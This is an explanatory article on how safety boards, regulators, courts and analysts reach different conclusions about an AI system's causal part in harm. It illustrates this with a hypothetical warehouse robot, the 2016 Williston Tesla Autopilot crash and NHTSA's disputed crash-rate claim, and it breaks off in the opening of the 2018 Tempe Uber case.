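# When independent investigators disagree about an AI system's causal contribution to harm

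## What investigators are asked, and what they mean by a cause

When an automated system plays a part in a death, a crash or an unjust official decision, several bodies often investigate how far the system caused it, such as a safety board, a regulator, the police, a court or the company that built it. They can reach different conclusions, sometimes from the same logs and photographs. One of them may have made a mistake or had something to protect. But two careful reports can both be accurate and still disagree about the system's part, because the investigators had different questions to answer or meant different things by "cause".

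In a hypothetical accident, a warehouse robot that carries shelving drives into a worker crouching in an aisle to pick up a parcel and breaks her leg. The robot steers using a machine-learning model that interprets its camera images, and the model had classified her as a shadow on the floor. A light barrier at the aisle entrance should have cut the robot's power when she walked in, but a supervisor had switched it off that morning because it kept interrupting deliveries. The aisle was also closed to people on foot, and she knew it. A software engineer can truthfully report that the model missed a person in plain view and that a better model would have stopped the robot. A factory inspector can truthfully report that the barrier was off and that a working barrier would have stopped the robot whatever the model did. The engineer and the inspector agree on every fact, but someone who reads only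 the engineer's report will see a failure of AI, while someone who reads only the inspector's will see a failure of management.

### What each investigator has to decide

An investigator's question comes from the law or the contract behind the investigation. So does the standard of proof, meaning how sure the investigator must be before making a finding. In broad terms:

| Investigator | Question | Standard of proof |
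|---|---|---|
| Safety board | What probably caused this accident, and what would prevent another? | Nothing more exact than "probable" |
| Vehicle regulator | Does this product have a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous? | Unreasonable risk to safety |
| Prosecutor | Did this person or company commit a crime? | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil jury | Did the defendant's wrongful conduct legally cause this injury? | More likely than not |
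| Coroner (England and Wales) | Who died, and when, where and how? | More likely than not |
| Public inquiry | What happened, and what should change? | The chair chooses |
| Company review | Whatever the company wants to know | None |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the main transport safety board in the United States, determines one or more "probable causes" of an accident under its published investigation rules (NTSB, 2022). Its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and it does not conduct them to settle anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Other government agencies may help collect the facts but have no say in the probable cause. The board may also list contributing factors, which helped bring the accident about but rank below the probable cause. Its safety recommendations can go beyond these findings and address deficiencies that have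 no direct connection to the probable cause, according to the guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that outside participants sign. The board can therefore urge a manufacturer to redesign a system without having found that the system caused the crash.

A vehicle regulator looks at a whole fleet. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall when it finds a safety-related defect. In a 2016 enforcement bulletin, it took the view that a weakness in automated safety technology is such a defect when it poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Such a defect can exist before any crash happens, and a system can contribute to one freak crash without being defective in this sense. ISHN's *Safety of automated vehicles gets government attention* reported that, under the bulletin, NHTSA may treat a semi-autonomous system as unreasonably risky if it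 does not adequately allow for a distracted driver who fails to retake control. A safety board might therefore name a driver's inattention as the probable cause of a crash while the regulator considers whether the designers should have planned for that inattention.

A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual elements of a crime as forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. Only a person or an institution can be a defendant, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. An AI system's error therefore matters to a prosecutor only if it bears on the guilt of a person or institution, and a decision not to charge anybody is weak evidence about what caused the harm.

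In a civil suit for negligence, the jury applies an easier standard but has more questions to decide. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The jury does not simply adopt a safety board's answer. *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, notes that the board's reports were not intended to replace fact-finding in a lawsuit, and federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of evidence in damages suits.

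A coroner in England and Wales holds an inquest to establish who died and how, and may not word the conclusion so as to decide a named person's criminal liability or anyone's civil liability. Official guidance used to call for the criminal standard of proof for a conclusion of suicide. In 2020, in a case about the death of James Maughan, the UK Supreme Court held by a majority that the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, applies to all short-form conclusions, which are standard phrases such as "suicide" or "unlawful killing". An inquest jury can now reach a conclusion of unlawful killing on evidence that would not support a criminal conviction.

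Public inquiries vary most, because a government writes the terms of reference for each one. In Britain a statutory inquiry has no power to rule on civil or criminal liability, and no statute fixes its standard of proof. A company that reviews its own accident has still more freedom and may keep its findings private. But a company that takes part in an NTSB investigation must tell the board about any review of its own procedures and hand over the findings. Some organisations avoid the word "cause" in reviews of their own failures. NHS England, as Porter and colleagues note, advises patient-safety investigators against using it because it is associated with blame and liability.

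### What "independent" can mean

An independent investigator is a person or body that neither made nor operated the system. Such an investigator may still have other interests in the outcome.

The NTSB invites organisations whose products or employees were involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties", because they know their own equipment best. The manufacturer's engineers sit in the working groups, examine the wreckage and sign the field notes, recording any objections beside their signatures. They may also submit proposed findings, but the board's staff do the analysis without them. Lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants may not take part, so the manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts while an expert hired by the victims does not. AOPA reports that many people criticise the process as lopsided for reasons like this, while crediting the board with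 much of the country's good aviation safety record.

Regulators have a different interest. The Federal Aviation Administration is by law a party to every NTSB aviation investigation, and it also certifies aircraft as safe to fly. A finding that a design was flawed can therefore reflect on the FAA's own approval of it.

Investigators also differ in their access to evidence. The NTSB can issue subpoenas and has sole authority over how anyone tests the wreckage, while a coroner or a claimant's expert usually has much less to work with. When a machine-learning model may have contributed to the harm, its logs, training data and older versions are generally on the maker's computers. An investigator can therefore be free of the maker's influence over the conclusions and still depend on the maker for most of the evidence.

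### Four ways to trace a cause in a single accident

Investigators use "cause" in at least five senses. An analyst can apply four of them using the facts of one accident, but the fifth, raised probability, requires figures from many accidents.

The most common meaning of "cause" in law is the but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both tort (the law of civil wrongs) and criminal law. In the warehouse, the model's error passes the test because a model that recognised the worker would have stopped the robot. The supervisor's decision about the barrier and the worker's decision to enter a closed aisle also pass. The test therefore produces a long list of causes without ranking them. Porter and colleagues accept this and ask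 only whether something was *a* cause of an event, so that nobody has to settle which cause mattered most.

Whether a component counts as a cause can depend on what the analyst imagines in its place. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, point out that a question about what would otherwise have happened is precise only when the alternative is fully specified. Suppose the analyst removes the robot's vision model. A perfect detector would have seen the worker, but an ordinary competing model might also have missed her, and a human driving a forklift might have been looking at a phone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give a medical example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A hospital uses software that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do. The software misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Even if the hospital agrees that a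 human would probably have caught the tumour, it may argue that using the software was the best policy and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. On their analysis, the patient's family and the hospital disagree about the right default for comparison, and more evidence about the tumour would not resolve that disagreement.

The but-for test fails when two faults are each enough to do the damage. In a variation on the accident, the robot is parked in front of the worker when a bug in its navigation program orders it forward and, at the same instant, a short circuit feeds power to its wheels. Either fault alone would have driven the robot into her hard enough to break her leg, so neither is a but-for cause of the injury. The software maker and the maintenance firm can each prove that its own mistake made no difference.

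Lawyers have a second test for such cases. A sufficient-set cause is a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright calls this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The bug, a charged battery and a worker standing in the robot's path were together enough to break the worker's leg, even without the short circuit. Without the bug, the other two conditions would not have been enough, so the bug is a cause. The same reasoning, with the short circuit in place of the bug, shows that the short circuit is a cause too.

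Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, make the argument with two fires that merge and burn down a house. They also reject a popular repair of the but-for test, which is to describe the harm in such detail ("a leg broken by two sources of power") that both faults become necessary to it. They object that this would let an analyst make anything a cause, even the victim's hat, by including it in the description. On the other side, Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, complains that US courts have let the vague phrase "substantial factor" displace the but-for test in any case with several causes. Juries may then find causation against conduct that was neither a but-for cause of the injury nor sufficient for it, and Weigand argues that the sufficient-set idea adds to this danger.

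According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold people liable when each of two culpable acts was enough to cause the harm, but mostly do not when each of two failures to act was enough. Many complaints about automated systems concern failures to act, such as software that did not brake or gave no warning. Suppose the robot's maker never issued an update that would have prevented the accident, and the warehouse had stopped installing updates anyway. Either failure alone would have left the robot unrepaired, so on the usual pattern neither firm would be liable.

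A third kind of test comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who defined an "actual cause" using a causal model, which is a list of the relevant facts with a rule for how each depends on the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the version that is simplest to state. The analyst changes the suspected cause and may freeze any of the other facts at their actual values. If the harm goes away for some choice of frozen facts, the suspect was a cause.

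His standard example has two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock smashes it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. Her throw does count as a cause if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, because the bottle would then have survived without her throw. Holding facts fixed in this way never makes Billy's throw a cause. By the same reasoning, the robot that hit the worker in the warehouse is a cause, and a second faulty robot that would have hit her if the first had not been blocking the aisle is not.

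In the case of the bug and the short circuit, this definition makes each fault only "part of a cause", because the harm goes away only if both change. If the analyst adds to the model a record of how the wheels got their power (from the bug alone, from the short circuit alone, or from both together), each fault becomes a cause. Halpern regards this as a merit because he thinks the model should reflect what the analyst cares about. It also means that two analysts with the same facts can get different verdicts from the same definition by drawing up different models. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. His earlier paper, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), argued that the rules of a model are not enough and that the analyst must add a judgement about what normally happens. It also gave conditions, met by all the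 examples he and Pearl had considered, under which a version of the sufficient-set test agrees with their definition.

Safety engineers often mean something broader by a cause. In the systemic sense, a cause is a failed control, meaning a safeguard that was missing or too weak at any level from the machine to the regulator. Engineers using this sense ask why a supervisor could switch off a light barrier without anyone else finding out, or why the maker had tested the model only on people standing up. Porter and colleagues name STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a widely used model of this kind. A failed control need not pass the but-for test. A poor inspection scheme can count as a cause, for example, even though nobody can show that a better one would have sent an inspector to that aisle before that morning. More traditional investigators rely on the but-for idea. *Alternative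 Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter, describes a procedure in which they use it to separate causal factors from background, then pick out root causes, the ones that threaten future safety. Trained analysts still disagree about whether accidents have root causes at all.

### Rates, and what they prove about one injury

Camera footage may settle what happened in a collision, but other harms leave no traces. Suppose the warehouse's robots set the pace of people's work, and most injuries there are strained backs. No recording will show whether a particular worker strained their back because of the pace. The investigator can instead compare injury rates, which brings in the remaining sense of cause, raised probability, meaning that the system made the harm more likely.

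Say that injuries run at 30 per million working hours with the robots and at 20 per million without them, in warehouses that are otherwise alike. The excess fraction, the share of injuries among exposed workers that would not have occurred without the exposure, is then

(30 − 20) / 30 = 1/3.

The robots caused a third of the injuries. If these rates are the only evidence, the chance that the robots caused any one worker's injury is also one in three. If every injured worker sued, a court that strictly applied the civil standard would dismiss every claim, because that standard requires that the robots more likely than not caused the injury.

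The same calculation explains why lawyers use a relative risk above 2 as a rule of thumb. The relative risk (RR) is one rate divided by the other, here 30/20 = 1.5. The excess fraction equals 1 − 1/RR, so it exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2. *Causality and Association* (2007) links this threshold to what some call the "51% rule" of the civil courts. It also reports a stricter proposal that the lower end of the RR's 95% confidence interval should have to exceed 2, because any measured risk is only an estimate.

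All this assumes that the robots prevent no injury that would otherwise have occurred. Dawid and colleagues show that without this assumption, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. For harms this rare, the upper bound is 1. So the rates alone put the probability that the robots caused a given injury between one third and 1.

The assumption could fail. Suppose half the hours are worked at night, when there are 50 injuries per million hours with robots and 10 without. By day, when the robots do more of the heavy lifting, there are 10 with and 30 without. The averages are still 30 and 20. But at night the robots account for at least 40 of every 50 injuries, so an injured night worker's case is at least 80 per cent likely to be due to them. By day the robots reduce injuries overall, and the figures don't show that they caused any given day worker's injury. Across both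 shifts, at least 40 of every 60 injuries are due to the robots, twice the share the averages suggested.

Investigators can rarely rule such a pattern out. Although a fall in the rate when the robots arrived would refute the assumption, a rise does not confirm it, because nobody can observe the same worker on the same day both with and without robots. For that reason *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns courts against treating a relative risk below 2 as proof that causation is less likely than not. Such a risk means only that the court cannot be sure the probability of causation exceeds one half. A claimant who bears the burden of proof may still lose for lack of evidence, but that is different from a finding that the system was harmless.

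Some lawyers would not let a figure like this decide a case, even when it is high. Wright and Puppe argue that the civil standard should require, and usually does require, at least a minimal belief that this defendant caused this injury, and that a statistical probability alone is not such a belief. They note that where causation is inherently impossible to prove, some courts have presumed it or made defendants pay in proportion to the probability. In the warehouse case, a proportional payment would be a third of each worker's damages.

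The distinction between general and specific causation underlies these disputes. General causation is whether a thing can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this particular harm. Dawid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who has a headache. A good trial can directly answer whether aspirin will help her, but it can only put limits on the chance that aspirin cured her headache yesterday. In their figures, 30 per cent of people recover with aspirin and 12 per cent without, so the chance that aspirin cured her is between 60 and 100 per cent. People often use evidence for one kind of causation in disputes about the other. A company may answer a claim about one injury with its good average record, and a claimant may offer one terrible case as proof that a product is dangerous.

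### Causing, being responsible and being liable

A finding about cause, in any of these senses, does not settle who should answer for the harm. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish causal responsibility from the duties of a role, from legal liability and from moral responsibility. The robot's vision model was a cause of the broken leg, but it has no legal duties. On their view it has no moral duties either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The supervisor had a duty to keep the barrier on, but whether she deserves blame depends on other facts, such as whether her manager had left her any practical choice.

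They treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for liability. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper with several of the same authors, allows an exception for vicarious responsibility, in which a person or firm can be responsible without having contributed causally, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. The warehouse company may have to pay for what its supervisor did even if no director had heard of the barrier.

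Courts have often blurred the line between causing a harm and being liable for it. In American law a "proximate" or "legal" cause is a factual cause that is also close enough to the harm for liability to be fair, so a jury that finds no legal cause may still think the machine helped to break the leg. According to Wright and Puppe, the American Law Institute, whose restatements summarise US law for judges, combined the two questions for 75 years before separating "factual causation" from "scope of liability" in its latest version. The "no worse off" rule is one limit on the scope of liability. It can excuse a defendant whose conduct caused the injury if something nobody was responsible for would almost certainly have caused it anyway. Lawyers often confuse this rule with the but-for test, which it closely resembles.

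Liability can also be misplaced. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for the human nearest to the machine, who is often the easiest person to sue and may bear all the liability for a decision that designers and managers shaped long before. The supervisor could end up in that position. A judgment against her would establish that she was at fault, but it would be poor evidence that the model's mistake played only a small part.

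## Williston, 2016: two federal agencies and one Autopilot crash

In 2017 two US agencies published findings on a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's name for driver assistance features that steer the car and control its speed. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so a human must watch the road while using it. The vehicle regulator, NHTSA, found no defect in Autopilot, but the safety board, the NTSB, found that its design had contributed to the driver's overreliance on it.

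### The crash

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was travelling east on US Highway 27A in a 2015 Model S. A truck coming the other way turned left across his side of the road. The car struck the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it, losing its roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither he nor the car braked. His last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, nearly two minutes before the crash.

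Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. It monitored the driver mainly through a sensor that measured force on the steering wheel, which detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds during that time. The dashboard displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel, and a chime followed six of them. The warnings never escalated to the second, louder chime.

NHTSA (2017) estimated that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds, and the NTSB calculated from the shape of the road and the car's speed that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see it. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield. A blood test showed that the truck driver had used marijuana at some point, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him.

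The car's emergency brakes would act only if its camera and radar both detected something to avoid. The camera's software recognised vehicles using a large dataset of rear-view images, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, so neither was suited to detecting the side of a trailer crossing the road.

### Why NHTSA found no defect

NHTSA opened its investigation seven weeks after the crash and closed it in January 2017. The investigation covered all 43,781 Tesla cars of the relevant models and years. NHTSA reported that it had not identified any defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency brakes, or any incident in which they had failed to perform as designed.

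The investigators compared Tesla's automatic brakes with those of other carmakers. NHTSA-sponsored research reported in 2011 had found that automatic brakes could not respond reliably to a vehicle crossing ahead. The investigators asked a dozen carmakers whether this had changed, and none said it had designed its brakes for crossing traffic in any model up to 2016. They also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track with an artificial vehicle, and neither car responded effectively when it crossed their path. Tesla's brakes were normal by this standard. They also worked the same way whether Autopilot was on or off, so they would have given no more help to a driver steering the same car by hand.

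NHTSA considered whether foreseeable misuse made the system defective, as well as whether it had worked as designed. Under US case law, a risk that comes from owners misusing a product can be a safety-related defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. The agency called distractions of more than seven seconds, such as this driver's appeared to be, "uncommon, but foreseeable". It therefore ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. They had thought about drivers who might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and had tested safeguards and put them in the product. NHTSA concluded that these steps appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk. It also gave Tesla credit for a software update in September 2016, four months after the crash, which withdrew Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver did not respond to warnings.

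The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, and it reserved the right to act later.

### Why the NTSB blamed the design in part

The NTSB learned of the crash when NHTSA opened its investigation, and then began its own. In September 2017 it gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's operational design had contributed to the overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against.

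The NTSB criticised two features in particular. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-keeping feature, only on highways and limited-access roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses. Highway 27A has junctions and private driveways, but the software let the driver switch Autosteer on there. The NTSB also concluded that the steering-wheel sensor was not an effective way to keep a driver engaged. Driving is mostly visual, and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking.

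The car's records prove that the driver rarely touched the wheel and that he used Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, but the rest of the case that the design contributed to the crash is inference. The board's probable cause gives overreliance as the reason for his inattention, yet the same report finds that investigators could not determine the reason. The two statements are consistent if the board meant that it did not know what he was doing instead of watching the road, but thought he felt free to do it because he trusted the car. Investigators found no sign that he was using his phone or a laptop, although damage made the checks on the phone and one laptop inconclusive.

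The board did not claim that a better sensor would have saved the driver. A but-for argument is easier to make for restricting the system by road. If Tesla had blocked Autosteer on roads with crossing traffic, he would have had to steer for himself on Highway 27A and would probably have been looking ahead.

Board member Christopher Hart agreed with the report but went further in a separate statement. He argued that Tesla's designers had not thought enough about how people behave, since few owners read the manual and many like to test the limits of an impressive car. He also thought the name "Autopilot" could make ordinary drivers think they did not need to pay attention. NHTSA had noted that regulators elsewhere were worried about the name, but had ruled the matter outside the scope of its investigation.

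### Where the two agencies disagree

Many of the agencies' findings are compatible. Both said that Tesla had not designed the system to respond to a truck crossing its path and that it did not respond to this one. NHTSA saw no failure because it compared the car with other 2016 cars, whose brakes would have done no better. The NTSB compared the driver with one who was paying attention, and asked why the system had let him stop paying attention. As with the warehouse robot, the result depends on the comparison. The overall verdicts are also compatible, because NHTSA was judging the risk across a fleet and the NTSB was explaining one death.

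The agencies do conflict over the safeguards against inattention. NHTSA thought Tesla had done enough, and the NTSB thought the steering-wheel sensor was not an effective safeguard. Timing explains some of the difference, because the NTSB's finding concerned the software in the crashed car, while NHTSA also considered the September 2016 update. But the updated system still relied on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, at highway speed with no car ahead, it would warn a driver after two minutes without hands on the wheel. The Williston driver had last adjusted his cruising speed one minute and 51 seconds before the impact. NHTSA's description of the system suggests that such an adjustment counted as a sign of engagement. If so, even the updated software might not have warned him in time.

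The agencies also disagreed about where drivers should be able to use Autopilot. NHTSA recorded that drivers could switch it on anywhere and that Tesla left the choice to them, but did not treat this as a defect. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in limits, and that NHTSA find a way to check that they had. More facts about the crash would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about how much a manufacturer must do for a driver who ignores its instructions. A jury later divided the fault for another Autopilot crash, at Key Largo, between the driver and Tesla.

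Both agencies depended on records from the car, so different evidence about the crash does not explain their disagreement. No commercially available tool could read those records, and the NTSB's investigators had to rely on Tesla and its software to retrieve and interpret them. The board warned that nobody could independently analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

### The claim that crashes fell by 40 per cent

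In its closing report, NHTSA also compared how often airbags deployed across the fleet of these Teslas before and after they received Autosteer, and stated that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40 per cent. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles, whether or not anyone was using Autopilot. NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles. Tesla later cited the figure in public, including after a driver died in California in 2018 with Autopilot engaged, as Insurance Journal reported.

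The numbers came out because Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company in Maryland, sued for them. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), the company's paper, describes the lawsuit and reanalyses the data. The company requested the figures under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". A judge ruled against the agency, and the government handed over the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The company had criticised NHTSA before, according to Insurance Journal, but it declares no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors.

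NHTSA calculated that the rate of airbag deployments fell by 39 per cent after Autosteer, from 1.33 per million miles (86 in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 per million (192 in 235.9 million miles).

The difficulty is in the mileage data. To divide a car's mileage into before and after Autosteer, NHTSA needed the odometer reading at installation, so it asked Tesla for it. Tesla apparently supplied the last reading recorded before installation and the first recorded after it. Where the two matched, the company inferred that this was the exact mileage at installation. For most cars, the readings differed or at least one was missing.

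If a car's last mileage reading before Autosteer was installed was 1,000 and its first reading afterward was 9,000, NHTSA counted 1,000 miles as "before", counted everything beyond 9,000 as "after", and dropped the 8,000 miles in between. If the car crashed at 5,000 miles and the owner installed Autosteer a little later, NHTSA included the crash in the "before" total but left out the miles driven between 1,000 and 5,000. If the "before" reading was missing, NHTSA counted no "before" miles but still counted any crash in that period.

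Quality Control Systems Corp. sorted the cars by what was known about them:

| Readings on record | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Deployments after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Before and after, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
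| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

The remaining 135 cars hardly affect the totals. The last two rows contain 18 "before" deployments and no "before" miles. Leaving out those 18 lowers the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 per million miles and removes more than half of the supposed improvement.

The second row is also a problem. NHTSA dropped about 59 million miles for these 8,881 cars, 2.6 times the "before" miles it counted for them. Dropping miles raises both rates, but it raises the "before" rate much more because there were fewer "before" miles to start with. How much more depends on when the owners installed the software. If all the dropped miles came after installation, the deployment rate for this group fell by about three-quarters, from 1.59 to 0.37 per million miles. If they all came before it, the rate rose by about 60 per cent, from 0.44 to 0.71.

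Among the 5,714 cars whose exact mileage was known, 13 per cent of the fleet, the rate rose by 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles.

### What the reanalysis can and cannot establish

Quality Control Systems showed that NHTSA's figure was unsound, but it did not show, or claim to show, that Autosteer causes crashes. It said it could not judge whether Tesla's data were trustworthy, and a result from its own statistical model was a reason for doubt. With mileage taken into account, the odds of an airbag deployment were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer was installed (95 per cent confidence interval 1.57 to 3.8), but in the same model, cars that drove further were less likely to crash. The company suggested that the data might be inaccurate, or that crashed cars might have been driven less because they spent time off the road for repairs.

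The 5,714 cars are also an unusual group, because all of them had been on the road before Autosteer arrived and survived long enough to receive it. A car wrecked beyond repair before then never entered the data, but a car wrecked afterwards did. This leaves some of the worst early crashes out of the "before" rate and could make Autosteer look more dangerous than it was. Indeed, 83 of the 86 cars with a "before" deployment were still running after the installation. Another bias works the other way, because some of the "before" miles were driven before Tesla introduced features such as automatic emergency braking. Data on similar Teslas that never had Autopilot would have helped to separate these effects, but NHTSA had not asked Tesla for them.

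Above all, the data show whether Autosteer was installed, not whether Autopilot was on during any of the 192 later crashes. Even if the rise from 0.76 to 1.21 was real and Autosteer caused it, only 37 per cent of the later crashes would be excess, and nobody could tell from these figures which ones.

Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the British safety consultancy Adelard, tried a different correction in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (Bishop, 2019), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He took the "before" rate of 0.76 per million miles from the 5,714 cars, raised it to 0.90 to allow for error, and used it to estimate how many miles the 86 early deployments implied. He then subtracted the missing miles from NHTSA's "after" total. This gave an "after" rate of 0.93, and he concluded that Autosteer made little or no difference. His method assumes that NHTSA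 had counted the missing miles as "after" miles, but in the second and third rows of the table it had mostly left them out. Without his subtraction the "after" rate stays at 0.81, which is also close to 0.76 given the margins of error he quotes. The method's weak point is its starting rate, which comes from the same 5,714 unusual cars.

The data are too poor to show whether Autosteer made these cars safer. NHTSA had retreated from its claim before it released the data. Insurance Journal reported that in May 2018 the agency called its comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective or whether it was engaged in the crashes. Tesla replied to the reanalysis that the data covered only about 1 per cent of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot. That is a fair reason for caution in applying a 2016 result to later software, but it applies equally to the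 40 per cent figure Tesla had been citing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thought an overworked agency had done a rough calculation that "took on greater significance than anyone intended it to".

The NTSB had already identified the missing data in 2017, when it recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles their cars travelled with automated systems switched on.

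### How NHTSA changed its view

NHTSA opened a second investigation in 2021, after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency workers were present, and gathered far more evidence than in its first. NHTSA (2024) reported reviewing 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or the other vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 111, the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer and the car left the road. The other 145 involved a loss of grip, for instance on wet roads.

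According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. In July 2023, in a fatal crash that closely resembled Williston, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

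The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's engagement checks and still were not paying enough attention. The NTSB had made the same point about steering-wheel checks in 2017. NHTSA now agreed that the controls were too weak for what the system could do, and it called Tesla "an industry outlier" after comparing its system with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. It linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot. It also criticised the name, which it had declined to consider in 2017, because drivers might take it to mean that they were not in control.

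The legal test hardly changed between 2017 and 2023. In 2017 NHTSA had already written that manufacturers must design with the inattentive driver in mind. But it then had only one fatal crash with a long distraction, and most of the other crashes it reviewed had developed in under three or four seconds. By 2023 it had dozens with longer warning, and it had compared how different manufacturers kept drivers engaged as well as how their brakes worked. This time the investigators relied mainly on what had happened in each crash, not on a crash rate. NHTSA explained that Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police report.

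Tesla filed a recall of just over two million cars in December 2023, after NHTSA had discussed these findings with it. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and the remedy was a software update. A list quoted by Teslarati includes more prominent visual alerts, extra checks when a driver uses Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The extra checks fall short of the NTSB's earlier request that the software enforce its own limits.

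On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the second investigation and opened a "recall query" to examine whether the recall had worked. It did so because it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, its early tests had raised concerns, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it (NHTSA, 2024). The following month the agency told Tesla in a letter that, with the camera covered, it could find no difference between the old and updated software in when driver warnings began, as reported in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

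NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by late 2026. Tesla had updated all but about 24,000 of the two million cars by January, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but the number of updated cars does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

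Outsiders still have trouble checking individual crashes. NHTSA now requires carmakers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched one such report to the death of a 64-year-old woman whose Model Y left a Missouri interstate in April 2025 and hit a guardrail. Local news coverage had not mentioned driver assistance. Tesla told NHTSA that the system had been engaged and that the company held the car's data, but it redacted the description of what happened. The public version shows that the system was on around the time of the crash, but not whether it steered the car off the road.

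## Tempe, 2018: police, prosecutors and safety investigators on Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the Tesla customers who relied too much on Autopilot, the car's operator was an employee whose job was to watch the car drive itself. She had been looking down until about a second before the impact. One prosecutor's office found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and another later charged the operator. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's management as a contributing factor, although its own analysis showed that people doing her job predictably stop paying attention.

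### The last six seconds

Shortly before 10 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software was approaching at about 44 mph, with only its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, inside. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

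| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
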